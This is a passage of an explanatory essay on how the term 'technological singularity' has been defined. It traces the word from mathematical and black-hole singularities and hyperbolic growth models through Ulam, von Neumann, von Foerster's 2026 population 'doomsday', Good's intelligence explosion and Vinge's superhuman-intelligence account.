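# What "the technological singularity" means: how the definition has changed, and whether unpredictability or the loss of human social structures should define it

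## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and what a definition has to do

The technological singularity is a turning point in history that some writers expect technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to bring about. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of such a point in the 1950s, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. They meant somewhat different things by it, and later writers have added more meanings. AISafety.info, a collection of introductory articles on the risks of AI, calls the usage inconsistent and notes that researchers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) have largely dropped the term. But several heads of AI companies said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun. Whether they are right depends first on which definition they are using.

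- On von Neumann's definition, the singularity is the point after which human affairs, as people have known them, could not go on.
- On the superhuman-intelligence definition, it is the creation of minds more intelligent than any human.
- On the intelligence-explosion definition, it is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines.
- On the unpredictability definition, it is the point beyond which people living before it cannot foresee what happens.
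- On the pace definition, it is a period in which technology or the economy changes faster than some threshold.
- On the returns definition, it is the point at which each gain in capability makes the next gain come sooner, so that growth speeds itself up.
- On the institutional definition, it is the point at which human social structures, such as states, law, markets, paid work and the family, cease to exist or to work as they did.

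All of these borrow a word that has a narrower meaning in mathematics and physics.

### Singular points and black holes

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving in the regular way it does elsewhere. A simple example is f(x) = 1/x. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives one. Saying that 1/x "is infinite" at zero is loose shorthand for this unlimited growth near zero.

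Anyone who uses such a formula to describe the world has to stop using it at the singular point. But people also discard models for many other reasons, such as finding a simpler or more accurate one, as Elias points out in an essay on the term. So the claim that the future will force us to discard our present models is much weaker than the claim that it contains a singularity.

In physics, the word is associated with black holes, regions from which nothing can escape, not even light. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a black hole has a point of infinite density at its centre, and this point is the singularity. According to NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy*, astronomers do not know whether it is a physical structure or a purely mathematical one. The singularity is distinct from the event horizon, the boundary around the black hole that no signal from inside can cross.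 For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the event horizon would lie about three kilometres from the centre.

Nothing breaks down at a black hole's horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a traveller who falls through it notices nothing unusual. The crossing is the last moment at which her light signals can escape, and people watching from a distance never see her cross. The horizon is an exact boundary, but she could not locate it with any instrument, because its position depends on the whole future of the black hole, including what falls in later.

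Writers on technology sometimes compare the singularity to the centre of a black hole, as Vinge did in 1983, and sometimes to its horizon. The centre suggests that the known rules stop applying for everyone, while the horizon suggests only that outsiders cannot see in, and life on the other side may go on much as before. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* traces an older image to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "singular points" at which a tiny influence decides a great outcome, as with a rock balanced on a mountainside. Prediction fails there too, but only because nobody can measure the influence precisely enough.

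### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Singularities in time matter most for the technological use of the word: some formulas for growth reach infinity on a particular date. Take a quantity x, which might be a population, the output of an economy or the capability of a machine, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows, and k is a positive constant. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^e. The number e (not the base of natural logarithms) measures how strongly that rate depends on x.

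If e = 0, that rate is k whatever the size of x. The solution is exponential growth, x = x0·exp(kt), where x0 is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, and x is finite at every date.

If e is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as x rises. Collecting the terms in x on one side and integrating from the starting value gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

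t = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

Since x^(−e) is 1 divided by x^e, it can approach zero only if x grows without limit. This is the function 1/x again, with the time remaining as the denominator. Such growth is called hyperbolic, and the date at which the formula goes to infinity is its finite-time singularity.

Now let k be 0.03 a year and x0 be 1, so that growth starts at 3% a year in either case.

| Years elapsed | x if e = 0 | x if e = 1 |
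|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 33⅓ | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 23 years and has grown about 2.7-fold after 33. The hyperbolic one first doubles in 16.7 years, then in 8.3, then in 4.2. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into 33⅓ years. After ten years, though, the two quantities differ by only 6%, which measurement error could easily hide.

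Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, describes a simple mechanism that would make e greater than zero. While human engineers design AI, their ability stays fixed and the capability of AI grows exponentially. Once AI does the designing, its own rising capability replaces the engineers' fixed ability in the equation, and e goes from 0 to 1.

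Weaker feedback can also produce a singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The formula supports this in one respect, since any e above zero gives a singularity. But with e = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the singularity comes much later, after 333 years. Over the first 33 years the quantity grows 2.8-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for exponential growth, so it would be hard to distinguish the two from a generation of data.

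Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. In one of Kendiukhov's variants, the designer's intelligence counts only through its logarithm. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and because the sum of that series has no limit, infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a class of such cases and adds the condition that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If every round of improvement took at least a week, for example, growth might be enormous, but the formula would give a finite value at every date.

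### What an infinite value tells us

No population, economy or machine can be infinite in size or power, so a formula for any of them that has a finite-time singularity must fail before the date it gives. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists usually take singular behaviour as a sign that the theory is inadequate in that region, and many see the centre of a black hole that way.

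The best-known prediction of this kind was for 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. They reasoned that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so a larger population grows faster per head. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, an abstract by Willms, shows that their equation was the one above with e close to 1. The equation gave an infinite population on the predicted date. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) lists the doubling times it implied: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then remaining before the predicted date.

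The formula did well for three decades. Willms found the population slightly above its prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the errors began around 1993. The formula gives some 180 billion people for November 2025, but the actual population a year later was a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day had been a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

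So the formula broke down more than thirty years before its singularity, for a reason outside the equation: people chose to have fewer children. The infinite value set a latest possible date for the breakdown, but didn't indicate when it would actually happen or what would come next. Kendiukhov is more hopeful about infinite values, treating them as useful idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime, as when water freezes. The population did change regime, but the change was a slowdown, which nobody could have predicted from a curve that was heading straight up.

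Kendiukhov also bases a definition on the infinite value. A "weak" singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The strong version doesn't require anyone to agree on a threshold, since a quantity that passes every bound passes any threshold. But Kendiukhov grants that infinite intelligence is out of reach in practice, so the strong definition is exact but no real event can satisfy it.

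### Cause, mark and consequence

An earthquake has a cause (rock slipping along a fault), a mark by which people recognise it (the trace on a seismograph), and consequences (such as fallen buildings). Seismologists distinguish these, and even use one scale for the energy released at the source and another for the effects at a given place.

Definitions of the singularity tend to mix causes, marks and consequences. In Transpolitica's definition, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans set off a radical break in human history, which takes a decade at most and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. The AIs are the cause. The short duration is a mark, which an observer could check. The break in history is a consequence for society, and the failure of foresight is a consequence for forecasters. The definition requires all four parts, but some can occur without the others.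 If such AIs arrived and transformed every institution over forty years, no singularity would have taken place on this definition, though most people would think that what they were worried about had happened.

Most of the rival definitions rely on one element. Superhuman intelligence, the intelligence explosion and increasing returns are causes, and the pace of change is a sign. The end of human affairs as people have known them, the loss of institutions and the loss of foresight are consequences. Some disagreements between supporters of these definitions are therefore about which element to use, not about what will happen. Two people who expect exactly the same events can still date the singularity twenty years apart if one dates the cause and the other the consequence.

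### Four requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which have to match existing usage, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning. Neither suits a word that people already use in half a dozen ways. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a middle course, explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that keeps its important uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he asked that the replacement be exact, similar to the old concept, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. Adapted to the singularity, with one addition, these criteria become four requirements.

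1. The definition fits how people have used the word. A definition that made the invention of the telephone a singularity would be about something else.
2. It gives a boundary that someone could recognise, if not at the time then afterwards. Exactness alone is not enough, as the event horizon and Kendiukhov's strong singularity both show.
3. It does not depend on who is observing. If the boundary falls in one year for an expert and in another for a layman, it may be a fact about the two of them and not about history.
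4. It picks out something that matters for decisions. A government, a company or a parent should have reason to act differently according to whether the event is near, far off or already past.

Carnap did not need the third requirement for most scientific concepts. It is added here because some writers compare the future to a black hole, which raises the question of whose view the horizon blocks.

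A definition can meet each requirement more or less well, and meeting one better can mean meeting another less well. Carnap was willing to give up much similarity for usefulness. For example, ordinary speech once counted whales as fish, and biologists were right to stop doing so. He also allowed several explications of the same word, each for its own purpose. A historian who wants to date the singularity and a legislator who wants to prepare for it may need different definitions.

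## 1958 to 1965: the end of human affairs as known, and the intelligence explosion

We know of von Neumann's singularity from one sentence by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. It appears in *John von Neumann*, a tribute Ulam published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958, after von Neumann's death in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

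### Ulam's sentence

Ulam described this conversation about technology without dating it or quoting it directly. He also didn't say who first used the word "singularity", so it may be von Neumann's or Ulam's own. In the sentence just before, he did quote von Neumann directly on a related worry, that people might stop valuing abstract science and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind".

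Ulam also wrote in haste because of a deadline, as he explained when he sent off a draft on 30 December 1957. His correspondence with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shows that the draft had the singularity sentence exactly as the *Bulletin* printed it. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam did revise other passages, such as one where he replaced some mathematicians' powers of "divination" with "intuition", so he had a chance to rephrase the singularity sentence too. He left it alone, which is some evidence that he was content with the wording but not evidence that the wording was von Neumann's.

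In Ulam's sentence, accelerating technology and changes in how people live give the *appearance* of approaching a singularity, which is a cautious claim. Beyond the singularity, human affairs as people knew them could not go on, and this is the only sign by which anyone could recognise the event. Ulam does not mention machine intelligence in the sentence, although he described von Neumann's work on the theory of computing a few pages later. He also does not say that the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable.

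A mathematician might still find unpredictability in the phrase "essential singularity", which in mathematics means a kind of singular point that is worse behaved than that of 1/x. As x approaches zero, 1/x grows without limit in size, but exp(1/x) has no single behavior. It is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. If x may also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often within any distance of zero, however small. Two paragraphs later, Ulam also remarked that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known, which singular points can obstruct.

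It would be rash to base a definition on the technical sense of "essential", because the word also has an ordinary English meaning and Ulam explained his singularity by what would end, not by what people would fail to foresee.

The harder problem is how much has to end. If humanity died out, human affairs would end entirely. Human affairs as we know them would also end if people lived on without states or paid work, or if they kept their institutions but came to care about completely different things, which was the worry Ulam had just quoted. His words cover all three cases but set no threshold for any of them. The phrase "as we know them" also depends on who "we" are. A farmer of 1800 might have thought that the office worker of 1958 had already left human affairs behind. Defining "we" as people living in the 1950s would solve this problem, but Ulam did not do so.

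### What von Neumann feared

His own writing is more specific. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* two years before he died, von Neumann (1955) wrote that technological progress was now taking place in an environment "both undersized and underorganized". He warned that the globe was dangerously small, and its political units dangerously unstable, for the explosions that people would be able to set off by 1980.

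Von Neumann's reasoning is about size as much as speed. The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* excerpts the central passage. In the past, when technology grew more powerful, people absorbed the change by operating over a larger area. By 1955 the effects had reached the scale of the Earth, and no larger area remained. A state can deal with a factory that pollutes one of its own rivers, but it cannot deal alone with a weapon that threatens a continent, or with deliberate changes to the climate, another of the essay's examples, because the consequences cross borders. He recommended a long sequence of "small, correct decisions" rather than a general cure.

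Von Neumann also thought that even fairly modest technologies change political and social relationships. In a passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that all experience shows this, that nobody can predict such changes beforehand, and that most first guesses about them are wrong. So he believed that even ordinary technological change has unpredictable social effects, including changes much smaller than the ones he was worried about. If every important invention has effects that people fail to foresee, unpredictability cannot be what makes a singularity different from the arrival of the railway.

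The essay therefore supports reading Ulam's sentence as a claim that the political order, a world of separate states each too small for the technology it has, cannot continue. It doesn't prove that reading, since von Neumann did not use the word "singularity" in it and his conversation with Ulam may have been about something else. Writers in the 2010s and 2020s returned to this institutional reading. Vinge instead thought von Neumann meant normal progress, not superhuman minds.

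### Von Foerster's equation

Von Neumann expected his crisis around 1980. Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors at the University of Illinois gave an exact date for theirs, Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as when each extra fruit fly in a milk bottle leaves less food for the rest. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made an exception for people, because people can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate mostly compete, and one animal's gain is roughly another's loss, whereas people form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature.

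They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the population N, as a·N^(1/k), where a and k are constants. This is hyperbolic growth, with 1/k in the place of the exponent e, and its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before the singularity and K is another constant. They fitted the curve to their 24 estimates by least squares and obtained:

- a singular date of 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way
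- k = 0.990, with an error of 0.009
- K = 179 billion, with an error of 14 billion.

Because k is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years remaining. For 1960, with 67 years left, this gives 2.7 billion people, while the true figure was about 3 billion. The curve typically differed from the data by 7%. The three called the date "doomsday" and, in passing, an "interesting singularity", in the mathematical sense.

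They argued that the result was stable. Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also acknowledged that the formula fails in the distant past, where its assumption about communication loses its meaning. Run backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Later data suggest that it fails much nearer to the present. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth began as a slow exponential and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating that hyperbolic stretch gives a singularity in 2030. Because the pattern began so recently, it seems to describe the industrial era rather than a general law about populations that can communicate.

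The following table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, all rounded.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 16.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 9.1% | 1.2% |

The world's population kept up with the formula until 1993, but by then it was growing only half as fast as the formula required. Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula implied, and the surplus took decades to run out. Shendruk notes that growth peaked in that decade, just after the paper came out. It fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, so the mechanism had stopped working nearly twenty years before the totals showed it. As late as 1987, the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*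 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The predicted doubling times were wrong in the same way. The widely quoted predictions multiply the years remaining by the paper's factor of 0.445. That factor looks like an error, because with k = 0.99 the paper's general equation gives 0.50, and so 34 years for 1960 instead of 30. The population of 1960 took 39 years to double, reaching 6 billion in 1999. At the growth rate of 2016, the next doubling would take about 60 years rather than the predicted five.

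### How seriously they meant it

Joel Cohen, the biologist who explained the birthday joke, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, whose last section is about that possibility. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family, and they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult.

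The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). The population is still growing, because people live longer and large generations are still having children. But the birth rate fell without a world authority running a peoplo-stat, and the measures the 1960 paper listed, such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children, played little part in most countries.

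One of von Foerster's readers had come closer. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) quotes a letter from von Foerster's papers, sent by a woman in Nova Scotia in November 1960. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

The archive also shows that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician before he became a scientist, was enjoying himself. In an early version of the paper, humanity would "choke" to death. The authors changed this to "be squeezed", which MacEachern finds clearer and funnier. When *Science* sent von Foerster a letter that it planned to print, he wrote a withering reply, then learned at the last moment that the letter was itself a joke and hurriedly rewrote his answer. In public he defended the article and never admitted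 to a joke.

The retrospectives of autumn 2026 disagree about how much weight to give this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, responds to a piece in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha says Birchenall credits the paper's innovative modelling and early successes and notes its ultimate failure, but misses that it was all tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that past data are a poor guide to any system that can regulate itself, and that people should act on population growth before finite resources limit it.

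Rocha's reading fits the text better. According to the paper's subtitle, the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. When the three replied to critics in 1962, they distinguished "projections" from "forecasts" in their title. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, and when the answer is absurd, the trend will not continue. Von Foerster's singularity is an argument of this kind. The calculation was serious, and population data matched it for a generation, but he did not expect the singularity to happen.

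### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he judged it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", not a singularity.

The argument takes up only a few lines, and some of its premises are unstated. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

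1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any human being.
4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could design a better machine.
5. The better machine would be a better designer again, and so on for its successors.
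6. These improvements would be large enough, and come quickly enough, to amount to an explosion.
7. So human intelligence would be left far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 7 hardly depends on the argument, because a machine that *far surpasses* everyone has already left human intelligence behind when it is switched on. Good wanted to establish that the process would continue after that, and this depends on steps 4 to 6.

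Step 4 has a gap because Good compared his machine with any single person, whereas thousands of engineers design computers over many years, with the help of factories and tools that earlier engineers made. A machine could be far better than any one of these engineers and still fall short of all of them together. Good's supporters can easily reply that the owners of one such machine could run a thousand copies of it. That is a good answer, but it adds an assumption about the cost of computing that is not in the definition.

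Good also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But that ability would lead to an explosion only if somebody decided to let the machine work on its successor and somebody built what it designed.

Good's argument depends most on step 6, and he gave no reason for it. Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because every machine could design a better one without intelligence rising without limit. Simple arithmetic shows this. Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 100 in arbitrary units and takes one year to produce its successor.

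| Size of each improvement | Time for each improvement | Ability of the tenth successor | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units at first, then half the previous gain | one year | 199.9 | 10 |
| 50% | twice as long as the last one | 5,767 | 1,023 |
| 50% | one year | 5,767 | 10 |
| 50% | half as long as the last one | 5,767 | just under 2 |

Step 5 is true in every row. In the first row, machines keep designing better ones forever, but none reaches 200. In the second, there is no ceiling, but the process takes a thousand years. The third shows exponential growth, which most people would be willing to call an explosion when ability grows by half every year. Only the fourth has a finite-time singularity, with infinitely many improvements in two years.

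Which row is realistic depends on the relative strength of two effects. Better designers find improvements more easily, but the easy improvements come first, and those that remain are harder to find. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that the concept of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle, and researchers had no way to measure it in 1965.

In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed to. His argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was superb at this but mediocre at diplomacy or poetry would start the same feedback loop. So an intelligence explosion could begin before an ultraintelligent machine existed, although Good treated the machine as the cause of the explosion.

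He was hopeful about the outcome, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". That phrase is close to both the consequence Ulam described and the unpredictability definition, but he used it to describe what would follow an intelligence explosion, not to define one.

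### Three different events

If a nuclear war had destroyed every modern state in 1975, human affairs as Ulam knew them would have ended, for the reason von Neumann gave in 1955. By Ulam's description, this would have been the singularity. Yet the war would also have prevented Good's intelligence explosion, perhaps for centuries, and population growth would have permanently departed from von Foerster's curve.

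Suppose a laboratory builds an ultraintelligent machine and lets it design its successors for ten years, but keeps them all in a sealed building and uses them only to prove theorems. Good's intelligence explosion has taken place, but Ulam's singularity has not, because people outside still go to work, pay taxes and marry. The case is far-fetched, since few owners would restrict such a machine to proving theorems, but it shows that the cause Good identified can occur without the consequence Ulam described.

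Von Foerster's event is harder to identify. The only real event that can correspond to his singularity is the end of the population trend that pointed to it. That trend ended in the 1970s judged by the growth rate, or in the 1990s judged by the totals. Its end was important because it changed the size of families almost everywhere. But it happened gradually and made the future calmer than the formula implied, and hardly anyone would call it a singularity.

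A government can use Ulam's version to see what it stands to lose, whatever the cause, but not to decide when to act, because that version has no threshold. A laboratory can use Good's version to identify the step that needs care, which is letting a machine design its own successor. Vinge was the first to describe Good's machine as the cause of something called the singularity.

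## 1983 to 1993: Vernor Vinge ties the singularity to superhuman intelligence

Vinge, a fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, a much later interview, he recalled telling the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, but that what came after superhuman AI would be fundamentally unintelligible. As he spoke, he realized that this was a little like a black hole, because so little information comes out of one.

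### The *Omni* piece and *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the main passage. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a kind of singularity, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole because neither can be penetrated. After that, people would no longer be able to understand the world.

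Ulam wrote about technology in general, while Vinge named one technology as the cause. Vinge also changed the consequence, from human affairs being unable to continue to people being unable to understand what came next. Either can happen without the other. For example, Vinge advised novelists in the same piece that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough that the world stays intelligible. Such a war might well end human affairs as we know them, but readers could still follow the story.

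Vinge referred to the centre of a black hole, but his later remark about how little information comes out better fits the event horizon, which hides the interior only from people outside.

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people emerge from suspended animation after some fifty million years to find the Earth empty. Stephens (2015) quotes one character's explanation in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the idea in fiction. Progress had been exponential for two thousand years, and by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, the basis of all other progress. Within decades they could probably achieve any goal anyone could state. Fifty years after that, their goals would have been beyond the survivors' understanding. The character therefore prefers to call the disappearance a "singularity" rather than an extinction, because it marks a point where "extrapolation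 breaks down" and new models are needed that are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

Here people cause the singularity by improving themselves, without needing a separate machine intelligence. Vinge also avoids describing these people. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes that suspended animation lets the plot skip the event. The survivors' only evidence is an empty planet, and some suspect a nuclear war or an alien attack instead. Defining the singularity by what outsiders fail to understand raises the same problem, because they may be unable to tell it from a catastrophe.

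### The essay of 1993

Vinge set out his reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March of that year. Its opening claim is that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He gave four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human
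- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

Good had written only about the first route. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, which is reasonable if they can fail separately. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge added in a later annotated version that the fourth does too, indirectly, so a halt in hardware progress would have set back all four.

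He based his dates on the same hardware trend. AI enthusiasts had been promising superhuman intelligence "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it were created before 2005 or after 2030. These dates refer to its creation, not to the changes it would cause.

The evidence for the window was thin, as Vinge acknowledged. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it closes the first gap in 20 years and the second in 66. Vinge also expected the software to be so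 tricky that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was well ahead of the brain. On that reasoning, the AI route could easily have taken until after 2030, although he thought the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier.

Vinge then argued that minds better than ours would invent much faster than we do, and that their inventions would include still better minds, created in still less time. Good had described the same feedback loop, but Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Animals mostly adapt to new problems at the speed of natural selection, which tests solutions on living creatures and eliminates the ones that fail. Humans can imagine an action and its results before acting, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that a mind able to run such simulations at much higher speed would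 be as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

The comparison explains why a better mind might be faster at problems it can solve by thinking. It explains less about problems that require waiting for real-world results, as when doctors give patients a drug and check who is alive five years later. It also treats two advantages humans have over other animals as one. We try out solutions faster, and we can think thoughts that they cannot think at all. Vinge's conclusion depends on the second advantage, which his argument doesn't address.

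Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the change would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought it fair to call the event a singularity because from then on "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

### Fast progress without superhuman minds

Vinge then quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, not superhuman intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote, and without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

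The correction rules out any future in which technology advances rapidly but the most intelligent minds remain human. If people had cured every disease and built cities on Mars between 2000 and 2020, using only human ingenuity and ordinary computers, life would have changed more than in any earlier generation, but it would still not have been a singularity on Vinge's definition.

He also left such futures out because he didn't expect them to last. He took the "glut" from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted an end to progress. In Vinge's version, hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, because nobody can automate the complicated design work needed to improve it further. People look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would upset this forecast.

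Five years later Vinge offered a half-serious law to explain how progress might stall. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The best possible software, on this law, improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If E is the effectiveness of the software, H the power of the hardware and c a constant, then

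E = c·log H

If H doubles every two years, E rises by a fixed amount, c·log 2, every two years. Exponential growth in hardware therefore gives only linear growth in what the software can do, and E's percentage growth rate keeps falling. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. But in a September 1998 message in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), he ranked as second most likely a future in which there is no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

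Vinge predicted that progress without superhuman minds would run out, and he defined the singularity so that such progress would not count as one even if it continued. Someone can accept either the prediction or the definition and reject the other. A blog post, *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), accepts that superintelligence deserves a term but objects that the older idea, technology that speeds up its own improvement until even the near future is unpredictable, no longer has one.

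If superhumanity defines the singularity, the definition depends on what counts as superhuman, and Vinge's essay is surprisingly little help with that. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, the third route had already produced superhuman intelligence in 1993. The threshold is even harder to place for groups. In his 1998 message, Vinge recalled that someone in the audience in 1982 thought the version with a networked humanity had happened centuries ago, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) he described humanity as a whole as a greater-than-human source of wisdom. He was most precise in a 2003 interview, Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge*, where he required beings smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative". That standard is close to Good's ultraintelligent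 machine, and it excludes both the PhD with a workstation and a machine that can do everything except write a good novel.

### The opaque wall

Vinge came to the idea of unpredictability through a problem in writing fiction. The Unofficial Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) recounts that he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while still at high school. The story is about a chimpanzee that gains human intelligence through a computer link. Vinge later proposed a sequel about a character with superhuman intelligence, but the editor John W. Campbell turned it down because he thought nobody could write such a story. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls this silly, since Campbell's magazine had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed.

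Campbell had a better case than that. A novelist can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build one, because the story only has to show what the ship does. But a brilliant character has to express brilliant ideas, and the author has to think of them. An author can spend a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, or choose the solution first and then write the clues, but the result is still a character who thinks human thoughts very quickly.

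Vinge wrote in the essay that by the 1980s, the writers who tried hardest to work out what technology might do "felt an opaque wall across the future". Earlier authors could place godlike minds millions of years in the future and fill the time before them with galactic empires. Now even an empire within the solar system seemed likely to come after the first superhuman minds, so a realistic story about such an empire would have to be about those minds.

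The argument behind the wall is nowhere set out in full, but it appears to be this.

1. To work out in detail what someone will do, a person has to be able to follow the reasoning by which they decide.
2. No human can follow the reasoning of a mind as far above ours as ours is above an animal's.
3. So no human can work out in detail what such a mind will do.
4. Once such minds exist, the detailed course of progress will depend on their decisions.
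5. So no human can work out in detail how progress will go once they exist.
6. Such minds will exist within a few decades.
7. So a few decades from now is as far ahead as humans can see in detail.

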